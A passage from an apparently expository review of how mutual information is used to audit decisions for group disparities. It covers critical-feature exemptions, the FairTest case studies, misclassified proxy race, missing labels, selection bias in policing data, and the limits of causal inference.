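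Other researchers let the auditor name the features that may justify a disparity. Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, call these critical features, and note that the US Equal Pay Act permits pay differences due to merit or seniority. Conditional mutual information given the critical features is a natural measure of the remaining disparity, but they show that it can raise a false alarm. Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each has high ability, which is worth one point on a coding test. The test wrongly gives everyone in group a an extra point. A company uses other information to correct for this and hires exactly the people with high ability. Among people who score one point, it therefore hires everyone from group b and nobody from group a. The conditional mutual information given the score is 0.5 bits, even though the company hired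 on ability alone.

### Two earlier tests of the approach

Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) introduced *FairTest*, a tool that searches an application's records for associations between outputs and protected attributes. It repeatedly splits users by characteristics such as state or age to find subgroups with stronger associations, then tests those subgroups on separate data and corrects for the number of tests. Only two of the case studies used mutual information, divided by the smaller of the two variables' entropies. The others used correlation, regression or differences in rates.

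Tramèr and colleagues simulated online pricing at the retailer Staples, which had offered discounts to customers near a rival's store. They applied a similar rule to simulated customers based on US census data. Nationally, 6% of both lower-income and higher-income customers paid the high price, and normalised mutual information was between 0.0001 and 0.0005. Among white Californians, 8% of lower-income customers and 4% of higher-income customers paid it, and the value was between 0.005 and 0.020. This local disparity was not visible in the national figure. The simulation doesn't show what Staples customers actually paid.

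In the Adult data, the normalised mutual information between income and sex was between 0.038 and 0.054. In a subgroup aged 47 or over with a mid-level education, 12% of women and 44% of men had high incomes, and the value was between 0.053 and 0.144. Restricting the comparison to this subgroup strengthened the dependence, but conditioning on all the features, including relationship and marital status, nearly removed it.

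Tramèr and colleagues also re-examined 1973 graduate admissions at Berkeley, using differences in admission rates. In the half of the data they used for testing, the university admitted 32% of women and 48% of men. After they accounted for department, the average difference was no longer significant, although one department admitted 85% of women and 63% of men. Differences in opposite directions can cancel in such an average but not in conditional mutual information. Calculated from the published counts, the mutual information between sex and admission is 0.017 bits overall, and that department contributes 0.004 bits to the mutual information conditional on department.

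In 2020, Steinberg and colleagues tested their classifier-based estimates on the Communities and Crime data, which cover 1,994 US communities. They trained a linear model to predict rates of violent crime and treated communities with a Black majority as the protected group. With little or no fairness penalty, the predictions depended strongly on race. Among communities with the same recorded crime rate, the model predicted more crime in those with a Black majority. This violates separation, but sufficiency nearly held. Increasing the penalty, which targeted a form of separation, reduced the estimated violations of independence and separation, but sufficiency no longer held and the predictions became less accurate.

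The estimates changed as theory predicts. Mutual information also did better in the test than the simpler average ratio of densities, which approached its ideal value while the model was still clearly unfair. But Steinberg and colleagues were adjusting their own model rather than auditing existing decisions, and they reported the results only as curves.

### Missing or misreported attributes

US lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race except for mortgages, so auditors often infer it from surname and address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show that the resulting errors mix the groups. If an auditor of the 60/40 lender misclassifies a random 10% of each group, the apparent approval rates become 58% and 42%, and the mutual information falls from 0.029 to 0.019 bits.

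Errors in assigning people to groups can inflate the measured mutual information when they are related to the decision. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in the north of a city and 40% in the south, regardless of race, and that group a makes up 80% of applicants in the north and 20% in the south. If each half has the same number of applicants, the true approval rates are 56% for group a and 44% for group b, which gives 0.010 bits. An auditor who assigns everyone in the north to group a and everyone in the south to group b would find 0.029 bits. Xin and colleagues compared inferred with self-reported race in data on North Carolina voters and car insurance premiums, and concluded that using inferred race can shrink or inflate a disparity.

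Many organisations have only some of the group labels they need. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) hid group labels from methods for making models fairer. This changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%, partly because a new seed also changed the sampled data. Tomar therefore recommends publishing the rate of change from such reruns as a baseline with every audit result. The experiment always used the true labels to measure disparities, so it doesn't show how much missing labels would distort those measurements.

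### Selection and biased outcomes

Records also leave people out. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) points out that police data usually cover only encounters that led to a stop, and that racial bias may affect who gets stopped. Suppose police encounter 1,000 white and 1,000 Black pedestrians, stop 100 and 300 of them respectively, and use force in 10% of stops in each group. Force and race have zero mutual information among the recorded stops, but among all the pedestrians encountered, Black pedestrians are three times as likely to experience force. Zhao, Keele and colleagues reanalysed such records in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) and found that analysts who ignore selection may severely underestimate the disparity in police violence. A lender's records have the same weakness if its staff discourage some people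 from applying.

Biased outcomes are harder to detect because the auditor treats the biased records as the truth. In the earlier example, two groups offend equally often but have recorded rates of 5% and 10%. If the groups were the same size, an auditor would find 0.007 bits of mutual information between recorded offending and group. Dutta and colleagues similarly warn that hiring decisions that perfectly copy past ones satisfy equalized odds but repeat any past discrimination.

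### Cause

Even complete and accurate records may not show whether group membership affected a decision. Dutta and colleagues describe a company that shows a job advertisement to men with high test scores and women with low ones. Suppose another company shows it to everyone with a high score, and half of each sex scores high. An auditor who sees only people's sex and whether they saw the advertisement will find identical records and zero mutual information for both companies. Conditional on test scores, the mutual information is 1 bit for the discriminating company and zero for the other. However, conditioning also produced the false alarm in the coding-test example. Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure based only on the observed distribution can meet all six of their conditions for measuring unjustified disparity, one of which is that the measure must be zero when group membership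 has no causal influence.

An auditor could get some of the missing evidence by sending the advertiser invented profiles that differ only in sex and seeing which ones get the advertisement. That would expose the discriminating company, but Tramèr and colleagues note that invented profiles can miss disparities that arise from correlations among real users. At Staples, for example, changing a customer's stated income without changing their address would not have changed the price.
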